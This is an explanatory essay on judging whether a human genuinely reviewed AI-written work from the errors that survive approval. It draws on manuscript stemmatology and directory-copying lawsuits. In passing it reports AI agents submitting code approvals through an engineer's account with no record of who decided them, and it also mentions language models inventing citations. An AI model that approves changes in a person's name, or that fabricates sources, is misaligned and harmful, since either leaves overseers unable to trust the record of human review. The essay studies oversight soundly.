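# Inferring from surviving errors whether a human reviewed AI output

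## What it means to ask whether a review happened

When an organisation uses an AI system to write something, it usually makes a person, called the reviewer or overseer, responsible for checking the output before anyone relies on it. If mistakes turn up after the reviewer has approved the work, a client, an employer or a court may want to know whether the reviewer really checked it. A surviving error, meaning an error in the AI's output that remains after a human approves it, is one piece of evidence on that question, though its strength varies a lot.

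In an invented case, a building surveyor visits a block of flats with a damp problem and gives her notes to a language model, which produces a twelve-page report. She signs it and sends it to the landlord with three errors remaining. The report cites a technical paper that does not exist. The repair costs in a table add up to £41,200, but the total printed under them is £42,100. The report also dates her visit to 14 March, but she wrote 4 March in her notes. The landlord finds all three errors and concludes that she never read the report.

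Much depends on reviews like hers. Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings. People score or compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. The result can depend on who does the judging. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, dropped the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. In software, a reviewer approves a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) before it merges into the product. AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands, stop to ask their users for permission, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that this makes ordinary users overseers too. Professionals sign AI-assisted documents. Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom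 experiment*, describes a newsroom that uses AI on more than 200 stories a day and has a human check every one. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

### Four claims

The landlord's complaint runs together four claims that need separate proof:

1. A language model wrote the report.
2. Nobody corrected the errors in it.
3. The surveyor skipped a particular check, such as looking up the references.
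4. Nobody reviewed the report at all.

For someone arguing from the errors, each claim needs more than the one above it.

AI authorship is the easiest to establish, though even that can take some work. The surveyor may say that she used a model. Coding agents often leave a marker on what they write, but not reliably. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) went through 786 merged pull requests at Bashi AI, a London startup where he is technical lead. He found explicit agent markers on 229 and attributed another 428 to agents because they came from his own account, which agents nearly always operated. Evidence of AI authorship doesn't show whether a review happened, since a surveyor can start from an AI draft and check all of it or none of it.

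Showing that an error went uncorrected requires both the model's original draft and the version the reviewer approved. The surveyor may have mistyped the date herself, or someone else may have mistyped it when her office reformatted the report after she signed. In software, code routinely changes after approval. At Bashi AI, the code-hosting platform GitHub cancelled 106 approvals in less than three weeks because the code had changed after the reviewer approved it. In a part of the codebase where GitHub did not cancel such approvals, an agent merged seven pull requests in 58 seconds, and the approvals for six of them were for an earlier version.

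An error can survive a review, so finding one is not enough to conclude that the surveyor did not look. She may have compared the dates and misread one. She may have spotted the wrong total, asked a colleague to fix it, and signed on the assumption that he would. Something similar happened at Bashi AI, where an engineer approved two pull requests on condition that someone fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. The platform recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes went in without the fix, even though the reviewer had caught the error. The surveyor may also have checked the report with a second AI model that makes the same mistake. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that different models' errors are substantially correlated, and that the correlation increases as the models become more capable.

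The claim that nobody reviewed the report rules out every check by anyone. Even if the surveyor skipped the references, she may have checked the dates, or a colleague may have read the report before it went out. A missing record doesn't prove the claim either. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review on 61% of 33,596 AI-written pull requests, but that figure would include a change that a developer read on her own screen, liked and merged without comment. In the repositories where they could compare AI-written with human-written changes, 29% of the AI-written ones had no recorded review, against 35% of the human-written ones. They say their results "raise challenges for interpreting review metrics as indicators of human oversight".

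Records of approval are no more reliable as evidence. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, all 263 merges into Bashi AI's main code (excluding routine updates by bots) had an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them, an AI agent had submitted the only such approval through Manji's account. Manji had made the decision behind some of the approvals that agents submitted for him and had left others to the agents, but he kept no record of which were which. He concludes only that nobody can establish who decided the 71, not that no human did. An outsider with only the approval log has little chance of finding out, which is a large part of why anyone would turn to the errors instead.

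### Genuine and nominal review

Whether a review "happened" also depends on what counts as one. A review is genuine if the person carried out the checks the role required, even if they missed some errors, and nominal if they approved the work without doing those checks.

Suppose the surveyor's firm asks whoever signs a report to read it through, compare its dates and measurements with the site notes, and open every reference. She read every line with her notes beside her but opened no references. The made-up citation has an author, a year and a believable title, so she couldn't have caught it just by reading the report. Her review was therefore nominal for the references but genuine for the dates, although she missed a wrong one. The firm never asked her to add up tables, though perhaps it should have, so the wrong total doesn't show that she skipped a required check. The landlord is right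 that something went unchecked, but mistaken in thinking that she never read the report.

A single sign-off can be genuine in one respect and nominal in another, and it can also vary from item to item, so the question of whether a review happened may have no single answer. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, gives an example from recruitment. A manager's training says to review every candidate's automated score, but the manager concentrates on the candidates the tool marks green and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers those red rejections rubber-stamped, however carefully the manager reviewed the green candidates.

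The definition depends on the reviewer's role rather than on a general idea of thoroughness because the same conduct can be fine in one job and cheating in another. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build training data from human preferences, let its annotators consult search engines and leading language models under strict guidelines. At Mercor, a company that supplies contractors to AI developers, using AI to rate AI outputs counted as cutting corners, and Futurism relays a spokeswoman's statement that some contractors had done it. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relays a similar report about OpenAI's raters. An engineer at Bashi AI told Manji that they usually read "a good part of the diff, but not every line" (the diff is the list of changed lines), leave the line-by-line reading to AI agents, and check what the agents found. Whether that review is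 nominal depends on what the team meant by an approval, which Manji advises teams to state.

An employer could require so little of a review that any click would pass, and its reviews could then be genuine but worth very little. Several writers on oversight want a stricter test for this reason. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) denies that a person who must click "approve", and does so without real judgement, is an overseer at all. The ICO asks whether the person has the authority, discretion and competence to change the outcome. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines effective oversight as oversight that makes harms rarer and less severe. These are good tests of whether an arrangement is worth having. A surviving error can help to answer a narrower, factual question, which is whether one person carried out certain checks on one report.

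The opposite problem is a role that requires more than anyone could do. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which is about policing, argues that properly verifying a long, fluent AI analysis means redoing the work the system was meant to save. Trattner's article says that "the check is cheap for whoever did the work". The surveyor had been at the flats, so she could have checked the date in a few seconds, but she had never seen the technical paper, so checking that citation meant going to look for it. If she had two hundred reports to review in one afternoon, she would open no references at all. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements where the reviewer lacks the practical capacity to judge independently. Her reviews that afternoon would be nominal, but most of the blame might belong to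 whoever set the workload.

### Errors left in, and verdicts that repeat them

Some reviewers give their own answer, such as a rating, a label or a ruling on whether the AI was right, instead of signing a document. This produces a different kind of evidence. Suppose an AI system grades the damp in forty photographs and gets six wrong, and a surveyor then grades the same forty. If she gives those six the same wrong grades, she may have copied. Her agreement on the other thirty-four is much weaker evidence of copying, because a careful surveyor would have agreed there too.

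Software that looks for an AI's writing style is no use on a grade or a multiple-choice label. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) compare workers' answers instead. They have a language model answer the same questions, then group the questions by the label it gave. Within each group, they measure roughly how often two workers agree on the same question, and subtract how often one worker's answer to one question matches the other's answer to a different question. Workers who looked at the items tend to agree more often when the item is the same. A worker who copied the model gives the same label throughout a group, so the two rates are about equal and the score is near zero. The method needs no answer key, but it works much less well against someone who does the work and then mixes in the model's answers.

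People who did look at the AI's output can also end up agreeing with it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people labelled quotations from community conversations, some of them with a language model's suggestions on screen. Those who saw suggestions often adopted them but worked no faster. On the main set of quotations, people working unaided averaged 54 seconds per item, and people with suggestions averaged between 66 and 91 seconds, though some of the extra time may have gone on a question about how good the suggestions were. People with suggestions also didn't fail the built-in comprehension questions significantly more often. They seem to have read the quotations and been swayed anyway. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there are signs that it is wrong, can therefore produce the same pattern of agreement as copying.

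Approvals are verdicts too, and it is easy to infer too much from a long run of them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act, though they reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click by reflex. That may well be right, but the company also grants that most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands. A careful user would approve nearly all of those. Requests that are known to be wrong to approve give better evidence. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor swapped one request for a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) caught it. Some of the others may still have read the command and misjudged it.

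*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) has a rule that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate "is not reviewing", which seems too hasty to me.

What we can infer from an operator approving every output depends on how many of those outputs contained errors. If the machine errs once in a thousand outputs and the operator has seen fifty, we would expect even a careful operator to approve them all. If the operator has seen fifty thousand and never overridden one, that would be very hard to reconcile with careful review.

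### Likelihood ratio, base rate and false positive

The likelihood ratio measures how much an error counts as evidence that a review was nominal. It is how many times more probable the error is if the review was nominal than if it was genuine. Made-up citations would be rare in AI-drafted reports whose signers opened every reference and much more common in reports whose signers opened none, so finding one gives a high ratio. A total that is £900 out would turn up at similar rates in both groups, since few people re-add a column they weren't asked to add. Its ratio is close to one, so finding it should hardly change anyone's mind about whether the review was genuine.

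The ratio also depends on which check we are asking about. The made-up citation is strong evidence that the surveyor didn't open the references, but much weaker evidence that she didn't compare the dates. Still, someone who skips one check is probably somewhat more likely to skip another.

The base rate is the share of reviews of this kind that we would expect to be nominal before looking at the errors. If almost everyone at the surveyor's firm opens the references, even a made-up citation may be more likely to come from a careful person's slip than from a skipped check. A weaker clue would be enough to suggest a skipped check if hardly anyone there opens them. Base rates are hard to find and don't transfer well between settings. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), novices making charts with a chatbot tried to verify the data only 3 times in 60 sessions, but nobody had made them responsible for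 verifying it, so we can't infer much about surveyors from that figure. Workload also matters. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal once the volume of material persistently exceeds what the reviewers can handle.

A false positive is a genuine review that someone wrongly judges to be nominal. Suppose the surveyor did open every reference, found one dead link, wrongly assumed that the journal had moved its archive, and signed. To the landlord, her report looks the same as one from a surveyor who opened none of them. If he complains to her firm, she is accused of dishonesty for an error of judgement.

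## How shared errors show that one manuscript was copied from another

Textual scholars have used mistakes to work out the history of documents for about two centuries. Before printing, scribes copied books by hand, and for most old works the author's manuscript and the earliest copies are lost. An editor may have three later copies, or sixty, that disagree in hundreds of places. To choose between them, she needs to know which scribe copied from which book. Usually nobody recorded this, so she infers it from the mistakes.

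The method is named after Karl Lachmann (1793–1851), a German classicist, although he wrote no theory of it, according to the University of Zurich's *Lachmann's method*. The French medievalist Gaston Paris applied it systematically in an edition of 1872. Paul Maas, another German classicist, set out the procedure in 1927 in *Textkritik*, a short, almost mathematical manual. His two most useful terms, conjunctive and separative errors, first appear in a one-page text from October 1935, which Ziffer (2021) published in *Stemmatologisches*.

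An editor can't tell how two copies are related from a correct reading they share, because each scribe may have copied faithfully from a different source. A shared mistake is more useful because some scribe must have introduced it. Paolo Chiesa, in Roelli's *Handbook of Stemmatology* (2020), takes an example from Seneca's satire on the dead emperor Claudius, which survives in three main manuscripts. At one point the oldest has *ac talibus viris* ("and such men"), while the other two have *actibus*, which makes no sense there. Two scribes are unlikely to have garbled the same two words in the same way, so both manuscripts must go back to a copy that already had *actibus*.

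Occasionally the cause of a copying mistake survives. In *Neo-Lachmannism*, Trovato cites a manuscript of Euripides with a speck of straw stuck to the page. The scribe of another manuscript, copying from this one, mistook the speck for a punctuation mark. The straw came off in 1960 after a scholar's lamp heated it and a librarian touched it.

### Conjunctive and separative errors

A conjunctive error is a shared mistake that shows two copies belong together. In Maas's definition, which the University of Antwerp's *error (conjunctive)* reprints, it must be "highly improbable" that the two scribes made it independently. The University of Helsinki's *Error, conjunctive* gives a simplified example from a commentary by the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas on a work called *The Divine Names*. Three manuscripts, N, T and S, differ by one word:

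- N has *causa quod omnia existentia sint*, roughly "the cause that all existing things are".
- T and S have *causa quod divina existentia sint*, with "divine" in place of "all".

The editor first has to decide which word is wrong. The context calls for *omnia*, so *divina* is the mistake.

Next she asks whether two scribes could have written *divina* independently. If that is very unlikely, T and S are related. But a scribe copying a book about divine names has probably been writing *divina* for days and might write it here out of habit, so a cautious editor would look for more shared mistakes before relying on this one.

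If she finds them, she still doesn't know how T and S are related. They could share the mistake because the scribe of T copied S, because the scribe of S copied T, or because both scribes copied a third manuscript that no longer exists.

To choose between them, she needs separative errors, which are mistakes in one copy that are absent from the other and that the other scribe could not have repaired. If S has such a mistake, then T does not come from S. If T also has one, then S does not come from T, and the only remaining explanation is that both come from the lost manuscript. The lost manuscript could still have been a copy of N. To rule that out, the editor would need a mistake in N that T and S don't have.

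The University of Helsinki's *Error, separative* gives an example from two manuscripts of Seneca's letters. Where the first correctly has that a man died *viridis* ("still vigorous"), the second has *viribus* ("by strength"). A little further on, the second correctly has that he carried out (*executus*) the duties of a good citizen, friend and son, where the first has only that he followed (*secutus*) them. Each manuscript has an error that the other lacks, so neither was copied from the other.

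That holds only if no scribe guessed the right word, as the entry warns. *Executus* looks guessable to me. A scribe with good Latin who read that a man "followed" his duties might well have put in the usual verb without seeing it in another manuscript.

### How easy the mistake was to catch

Maas's definition of a separative error accounts for this problem. The University of Antwerp's *error (separative)* quotes him as defining it as an error that we can feel confident no scribe removed by conjecture, meaning by thinking about the text without consulting another copy. He adds that our confidence has to rest on what we know of "the state of conjectural criticism in the period" between the two manuscripts. The same mistake might be good evidence between two ninth-century copies but useless once fifteenth-century scholars had started improving their texts. The method therefore depends on judging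 how likely a particular kind of reader was to notice a particular mistake.

When a mistake is missing from one copy, an editor asks whether a scribe could have removed it. The landlord in the damp case has a mistake that is still in the signed report, and he asks whether a surveyor who did her job would have removed it. Both are judging how likely someone was to correct the mistake, but the editor needs a correction to be unlikely and the landlord needs it to be likely. An error that nobody would notice is therefore the ideal separative error but nearly worthless as evidence against a reviewer, as the wrong total in the damp report was.

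The errors a reader can notice also depend on which documents she has beside her. She could not tell from the wording alone that the surveyor's 14 March should be 4 March, but she could by checking the site notes.

For the same reason, a correction can be evidence in the reviewer's favour. If the AI's draft gave the date as 14 March and the signed report corrected it to 4 March, someone must have consulted the notes or remembered the day. Trovato recounts that the Italian classicist Sebastiano Timpanaro reasoned this way about manuscripts. When a copy had correct readings that no medieval scribe could have guessed, Timpanaro inferred that the scribe had compared a different manuscript, since lost. A surveyor accused of signing without looking could use such a correction in her defence if someone had kept the draft.

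### Mistakes that people make independently

Some mistakes are so easy to make that several scribes make them without copying one another. Manuscript scholars call this polygenesis, and the University of Helsinki's *Polygenesis* attributes it either to chance or to conditions that make certain errors more likely. Chiesa's example is a scribe who leaves a name out of a list of similar names.

It isn't always clear which shared mistakes are evidence of a common source. In the satire on Claudius, Seneca mentions a *Faba mimum*, a low kind of stage farce. Two of the manuscripts have the common word *nimium* ("too much") in place of the rare *mimum*. Chiesa doesn't count this as evidence because two scribes could easily have made the same change independently. All three have *fama* or *famam* ("fame") in place of *Fabam*, and he accepts this as evidence of a common source. But a scribe who had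 never heard of the farce might also have made that change independently.

The University of Helsinki's *Error, indicative or significant* reports that some scholars now weight errors instead of sorting them into good and bad evidence. Another approach is to count the shared errors. Alberto Vàrvaro, whom Trovato quotes, argued in 1970 that one weak shared error may be a coincidence but that a long run of them is much less likely to be. Trovato would use such a run only to confirm a relationship that a few strong errors have already established. Investigators of exam cheating later quantified the same idea, and courts have applied the underlying argument in copyright cases.

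In reviewed AI work, the equivalent is an error that many writers make. Suppose the model's draft and the surveyor's final report both blame rising damp for what is really condensation. If surveyors often confuse the two, she may have examined the wall and reached the wrong diagnosis herself. The error would then look like one she had failed to remove from the draft, even though she had made it independently. Her grades for the damp photographs raise the same difficulty, because a photograph that misleads the AI may also mislead a careful surveyor.

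### Scribes who repaired their source

Scribes also corrected what they copied. An obvious grammatical slip is poor evidence of descent because any competent scribe might have corrected it, and an editor who grouped manuscripts by that slip would leave out the ones where it had been corrected. Vàrvaro thought that copyists of Greek and Latin works tended to respect the text they were copying, while copyists of works in French or Italian changed it freely and rarely left a damaged passage alone for long. Their repairs were often wrong and made the relationships between manuscripts harder to trace.

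A reviewer who fixes only obvious errors has a similar effect. Suppose the surveyor skims the draft for two minutes, corrects four spelling mistakes and a heading, and signs. The remaining errors are the subtle ones, which a careful reviewer is also most likely to miss. From the signed report alone, the landlord would struggle to tell whether the surveyor skimmed the draft or reviewed it thoroughly and missed a few errors.

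A spellchecker or a second AI model that she asked to tidy the text could have made the corrections instead of her. So finding few errors in a report is weak evidence that anyone read it. A glaring error is better evidence that nobody did, because even someone skimming the report should have caught it.

### Copies with more than one source

The method assumes that each scribe copied from one manuscript. Many used two or more, and scholars call the result contamination. If a clever scribe compares two faulty manuscripts and picks the better reading wherever they differ, his copy may have no visible mistakes. Chiesa observes that this copy would look like the best manuscript of all but be the worst for tracing descent, because every mistake that could have revealed its sources is gone.

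Maas thought contamination had no cure, and his remark that no herb has grown against it (*Gegen die Kontamination ist kein Kraut gewachsen*) is one of the best-known lines in the field. Kiss (2016), in *Taking the Measure of Lachmann and Bédier*, points out that the 1950 edition said "no herb has *yet* grown", and that Maas removed the "yet" in 1957.

A scribe could also switch from one book to another partway through. Giovanni Palumbo, writing in Roelli's handbook, imagines a manuscript B that shares one telling mistake with A at line 100 and another at line 1,200. The editor concludes that A and B belong together. But the scribe of B copied lines 600 to 900 from a book in a different family, and if no telling mistake falls in that stretch, the editor will never find out. Such changes are common. Trovato and a colleague found a change of source in more than 15% of the manuscript tradition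 of Dante's *Commedia*.

Editors have two partial remedies. Jacques Froger, a Benedictine monk who wrote on automating textual criticism in the 1960s, proposed going by frequency. If a manuscript agrees with one group fifteen times and with a conflicting group once, he put the chance that the first grouping is right at 15 in 16, or about 94%. His calculation gives every agreement the same weight, no matter how easy the mistake is to make, and it doesn't identify which passages came from another source. Palumbo's suggestion is more useful for finding those passages. He would look at all the shared readings, including the correct ones, for a point where the pattern of agreement shifts.

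A corresponding problem arises when a reviewer checks only part of a text. Suppose the surveyor compares the first five pages of her report with her notes, then signs it without reading the other seven. Errors on pages 8 and 11 are then evidence about the end of the report, not the beginning. Paolo Divizia, whom Trovato also quotes, similarly points out that the further a passage in a manuscript is from a telling mistake, the less we can infer about it from the mistake.

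If the draft survives, the surveyor's corrections may show where she stopped reviewing it. A dozen corrections on the first five pages and none afterwards would suggest that she stopped partway through, although the later pages may have needed fewer.

### Bédier's objection and Maas's reply

The best-known attack on the method came from Joseph Bédier, a pupil of Gaston Paris. In 1928 he reported that, of 110 family trees editors had drawn for French texts, 105 had exactly two branches descending from the top. He found it hard to believe that so many texts had really been transmitted this way, and suspected that editors were unconsciously favouring two branches because that gave them more freedom to choose between readings. With three branches, an editor has to print the reading that two of them share against the third. With two, she can print whichever reading she prefers whenever they disagree.

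He also thought the reasoning was circular. Editors have to know which readings are mistakes before they can draw the tree, and they then use the tree to decide which readings are mistakes. He advised editors to pick one good manuscript, print it, and correct only its most obvious errors.

Maas replied in 1937 that three surviving manuscripts can be related in 22 ways. Twelve of those trees have two branches at the top, one has three, and in the other nine a single line of descent runs from a surviving manuscript. Two-branched trees should therefore be common even if editors have no bias. Hoenen, Eger and Gehrke (2017), in *How Many Stemmata with Root Degree k?*, extended the count to larger numbers of manuscripts and found that the share of two-branched trees levels off at about 60%.

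That is still far below Bédier's 95.5%. The gap narrows if we leave out trees with a single line from the top, which editors seldom draw. On Hoenen and colleagues' figures, the share of two-branched trees for fifteen manuscripts then rises to about 79%, close to the 80% to 86% in three later collections of published trees. But the argument treats every possible tree as equally likely, and there is no good reason to think that the way manuscripts were copied and lost made them so.

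Trovato and Vincenzo Guidi later studied the effect of losing manuscripts by randomly deleting copies from the family tree of a sixteenth-century printed work. When they removed 70% to 90% of the copies, the chance that the tree would shrink to two branches was at least 60% in the cases they studied. Critics objected that printed editions don't descend from one another as manuscripts do. Even so, heavy losses probably explain a good part of what Bédier saw. His other complaint, that editors are free to decide what counts as a mistake, doesn't depend on how often trees have two branches.

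That complaint applies more strongly to the landlord, who wants his money back and decides which errors no careful surveyor could have missed only after finding them. If he argues that she was careless because the errors were easy to spot, and that they must have been easy to spot because only a careless person would have left them in, he is arguing in Bédier's circle. One way to avoid this, which Maas could not use with ninth-century monks, is to give the same draft to several other surveyors who know nothing about the dispute, ask them to carry out the checks her firm requires, and count how many catch each error.

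## Copied mistakes and planted entries in copyright cases

Publishers of directories and maps have accused one another of copying since the nineteenth century, and shared mistakes have often been their best evidence. Their lawsuits are closer to the landlord's complaint than manuscripts are, because a directory compiler was supposed to find out who lived where, while a scribe was supposed to copy. Judges had to decide whether the compiler had done that work or relied on a rival's directory.

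In the early directory cases, English judges allowed a later compiler to use a rival's book to check his own findings, but for little else. Under one version of the rule, anyone compiling a road-book had to count the milestones himself, and anyone mapping a newly discovered island had to survey it as if he had never seen another map of it.

### Thirty-nine errors in the Social Register

In *List Pub. Co. v. Keller* (1887), Judge Wallace of the federal Circuit Court for the Southern District of New York thought this too strict for two rival directories of fashionable New Yorkers, The List and the Social Register. People bought such directories for their choice of names, so Wallace would let the later compiler look up spellings and addresses in the earlier book, provided he had chosen the people himself.

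The List contained about 6,000 of the 313,000 names in the general city directory. The Social Register, which came out more than a year later, contained about 3,500, and over 2,800 of those were also in The List. Wallace called this overlap "quite inconclusive" on its own. Two people who know the same society will choose many of the same names, and the addresses for those names then have to match.

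Wallace was much more impressed by 39 errors in The List that the Social Register repeated. Some were misprints or wrong addresses, and others were entries for people who had died or never existed. He called shared errors "one of the surest tests of copying" and held that when they appear, the court will presume copying unless the defendant produces clear evidence against it.

The defendant said his book came from several private visiting lists, which someone had supplied to a man named Ashmore for the purpose. That might account for a dead man or an old address, since a private list can be out of date, but it hardly accounts for people who never existed. Wallace wanted to see the lists. If the defendant couldn't produce them, he should have explained why and called witnesses to confirm that they had existed and to say where they came from and what was in them. Lawyers who file AI-written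 briefs citing invented cases now face similar demands for an explanation.

Wallace "reluctantly" ruled against the defendant and granted a preliminary injunction, which applies until the full hearing. The injunction covered only the parts of the Social Register that matched The List. He left open the possibility that better evidence would later overturn the presumption.

The surveyor would be less able than this defendant to produce records, and having none would be less suspicious. Anyone who compiles a directory from visiting lists must have had the lists, but a surveyor can read a reference without leaving any record to show a court, unless her firm asks her to log it.

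A larger difference between the two cases is what has to be proved. Without a confession, copyright plaintiffs usually prove copying by showing that the defendant had access to their work and that his own work resembles it. *Proving Copying* (Balganesh and Menell, 2022) defends a sliding scale on which strong proof of one makes up for weak proof of the other. In the damp case nobody disputes access or resemblance, because the surveyor had the AI's draft and was allowed to use it. The landlord has to show that she used it without checking it.

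### Why trivial mistakes tell so much about copying

*General Drafting Co. v. Andrews* (1930), a case in the Second Circuit (the federal appeals court that covers New York), involved a mapmaker named Tudor who had worked for General Drafting until 1925. In 1926 his new firm published a road map covering much the same area as four of General Drafting's. Tudor admitted having one of his former employer's maps in front of him, but said he had used it for comparison and had not copied from it.

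General Drafting's lawyers found at least sixteen of its spelling mistakes on Tudor's map. Both maps gave about seventeen towns the same wrong population symbols, often off by several thousand people. Both also put the Walkill river on the wrong side of the main road between two towns, and cut at least four roads short at the same arbitrary points. These were ordinary slips and shortcuts, and nothing in the judges' account suggests that General Drafting had planted any of them.

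Tudor had an explanation for each of them. He said the misspellings were typing errors or spellings he had picked up in his old job. Where his population figures differed from his reference books and agreed with General Drafting's, he claimed he had estimated them. He said he had ended the roads where he did because he wasn't sure they continued. The judges accepted that coincidence or old habits might explain one or two of the misspellings, but not sixteen.

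His records made his account even less credible. He said he had lost some of the intermediate photographic copies and that the final drawing had been destroyed. One copy he did produce had marks around seven misspellings, although he said he had learned of them only when General Drafting sued. He also produced the volume of the 1920 census that he said he had used in April 1926, but the Census Bureau's covering letter between its pages was dated 10 August 1926.

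The judges thought it counted against him that many of the shared details were trivial. A mapmaker who uses a rival's map only to check his own will look up things that matter, such as whether a highway goes through a town, rather than small details whose absence no motorist would notice. If the small details match as well, he probably copied them along with everything else.

As with manuscripts, a trivial error is good evidence of copying because it is easy to overlook, and for the same reason it is poor evidence against a reviewer. An error in the recommended repair would be stronger evidence against the surveyor, because a careful surveyor would check the repair.

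### Streets that do not exist

Some map publishers deliberately add a trap street, a small invented road that a rival can only have got from their map. The OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Copyright Easter Eggs* gives the example of Lye Close, which appeared on an A–Z map of Bristol where there are only houses.

*Alexandria Drafting Co. v. Amsterdam* (1997), a case in the federal district court in Philadelphia, involved about 200 traps that Alexandria had planted in its maps of the region, mostly as short dead-end streets. Traps appeared 81 times in five products of a smaller rival, Franklin Maps. One of the people who found them was Kenneth Easterday, who had led the drawing of Franklin's 1993 atlas before joining Alexandria.

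Easterday testified that he had copied from Alexandria's maps. He believed his employer allowed this as long as he verified whatever he took, either in another source or by driving to the place. The owner, Andrew Amsterdam, had meant the maps to be used only for double-checking. Judge Gawthrop found that Amsterdam's instructions had been unclear.

All 81 appearances of planted traps prove copying equally well, but they differ as evidence of whether anyone checked the copied material. The 1993 atlas showed 34,000 streets. About 60% of its information came from public maps and most of the rest from Alexandria, yet it contained only four traps. Someone who copied that much without checking should have picked up far more, unless he happened to copy where there were few traps. The low count therefore gives some support to Easterday's claim that he verified what he took. The 1995 edition had 29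 traps, which Amsterdam blamed on Easterday's sloppy updating. The other 48 were in three older maps, and Amsterdam blamed those on an employee he had fired for copying from Alexandria instead of doing research at the courthouse.

To measure how well Easterday checked, we would need to know how many traps were in the parts he copied. The judge had no reason to find out, because by 1997 it no longer mattered legally whether a mapmaker had done his own checking, a change that came from a dispute over a telephone book.

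### Four invented telephone listings

Feist Publications produced a directory covering a large part of north-west Kansas. Ten of the eleven telephone companies in the area sold it their listings. The eleventh, Rural Telephone Service, refused, so Feist used Rural's directory without permission.

According to the trial judge in *Rural Tel. Service Co. v. Feist Publications, Inc.* (1987), Feist took the listings in Rural's directory, removed those it couldn't use, sorted the rest by town and sent them to verifiers it had hired locally. It told them to telephone every listing and try to confirm the name, address and number. They returned the lists with corrections in pencil. Even so, Feist's 1983 directory contained four fictitious listings that Rural had planted.

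The Kansas court treated the four planted listings as strong evidence of copying, which Feist had admitted anyway. It gave Feist no credit for checking listings by telephone. Under the rule American courts then applied to directories, a compiler had to do his own canvass first, and verifying a rival's entries afterwards was no defence.

Feist's procedure was much more like reviewing an AI draft than anything Tudor did. Feist started from someone else's text and paid people to check it, yet four planted listings survived. A verifier may have skipped those calls, or she may have rung the numbers, got no answer and left the listings in, which an instruction to *try* to confirm them would allow. The courts never had to decide which happened.

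There is good evidence that the verifiers did a lot of work. The Supreme Court noted in its 1991 opinion, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Foundations of Copyright & Fairness and Personality Theories*, that they had investigated 4,935 of Rural's listings, and that a typical entry in Feist's book gave a street address while most of Rural's did not. Somebody had to obtain those addresses, and the surveyor could use a similar addition in her defence, just as she could a correction, if the AI had no way of knowing the added information.

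We also can't tell from the four listings how well the verifiers did, because neither opinion gives the total number of fictitious entries Rural planted. The trial judge wrote only that there were "a number of" them. The verifiers would have caught one entry if Rural planted five, or 98% of the entries if it planted two hundred.

Rural won in the lower courts but lost in the Supreme Court, although nobody doubted that Feist had copied. At least 1,309 of Feist's 46,878 listings matched Rural's, including the four fakes. The justices held that copyright protects originality, not effort. Names and telephone numbers are facts, and putting them in alphabetical order is not original. The justices rejected the older "sweat of the brow" theory, under which a compiler earned a copyright by working hard to collect facts, and rivals had to repeat that work.

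Alexandria lost for similar reasons. Judge Gawthrop said that the traps put copying "beyond cavil", but also that a publisher who presents an invented street as a real one can't then claim it as a creative work. He found that the only original thing Franklin had copied was the order of a list of eighteen road names, which was too little to matter. In both cases the shared errors proved copying, but the copying wasn't illegal, so neither defeat is a reason to think that such errors are weak evidence.

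### The directory of Lebanon, Pennsylvania

A case from before this change is the most useful one for judging a review, because the judge worked out how much of the book the defendants had checked. R.L. Polk & Co. published a directory of Lebanon, Pennsylvania, for 1948, and a competitor named Musser published one for 1949. Musser's directory listed over 47,000 names of people and streets, including fourteen fake ones (ten people and four streets) that Polk had planted to catch copyists.

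In *RL Polk & Co. v. Musser* (1952), Chief Judge Kirkpatrick of the federal district court in Philadelphia held that the fourteen made a prima facie case of copying, which stands unless the other side answers it. Musser never explained how they got into the book. The defence suggested that Polk might have planted them with the help of one of Musser's own workers, but it had no evidence.

Musser could show where the rest of the directory had come from. He had paid eighteen enumerators $845.60 to go from house to house, and they turned in 46,896 names. Kirkpatrick compared the two directories himself, page by page. He found many differences in addresses, occupations and the names of family members, which he considered the strongest kind of evidence that the work was original.

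That left at most 450 names, which someone had added after the enumerators finished. Most of them filled gaps where an enumerator had found nobody at home or had apparently missed part of a street. The supervisor, Miss Jones, testified that in such cases she checked Polk's directory to see whether anyone lived there, and if so went to the house to get the information first-hand. She said she did this with "most" of the houses. Kirkpatrick believed her, and concluded from the word "most" that for some houses she had just copied Polk's entry.

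He then made what he called a very liberal allowance and assumed that half of the 450 names were copied. Those 225 names made up a little under half of one percent of the book. The law at the time required copying of a substantial part, and he ruled that Polk had failed to prove that "by a narrow margin". He rejected Polk's argument that it must win because Musser had failed to explain the traps.

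The fourteen traps correctly showed that somebody had entered names without checking them, but they would have been badly misleading about the other 47,000 entries. An invented resident could hardly get into the book through a house-to-house canvass, so the traps were concentrated in the small part of the work where the checking had lapsed. Even on Kirkpatrick's generous estimate, they made up about one in sixteen of the copied entries.

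The surveyor's made-up citation may be like this. It could show that she left some references unopened without showing that she opened none. Even if she couldn't explain the citation, she could answer the wider accusation as Musser did, with evidence of what she did check. But this defence would work less well for her than it did for him. Polk had to prove that the copying was substantial, whereas if the surveyor's firm requires her to open every reference, skipping even one is a breach. Miss Jones would have breached such a rule too.

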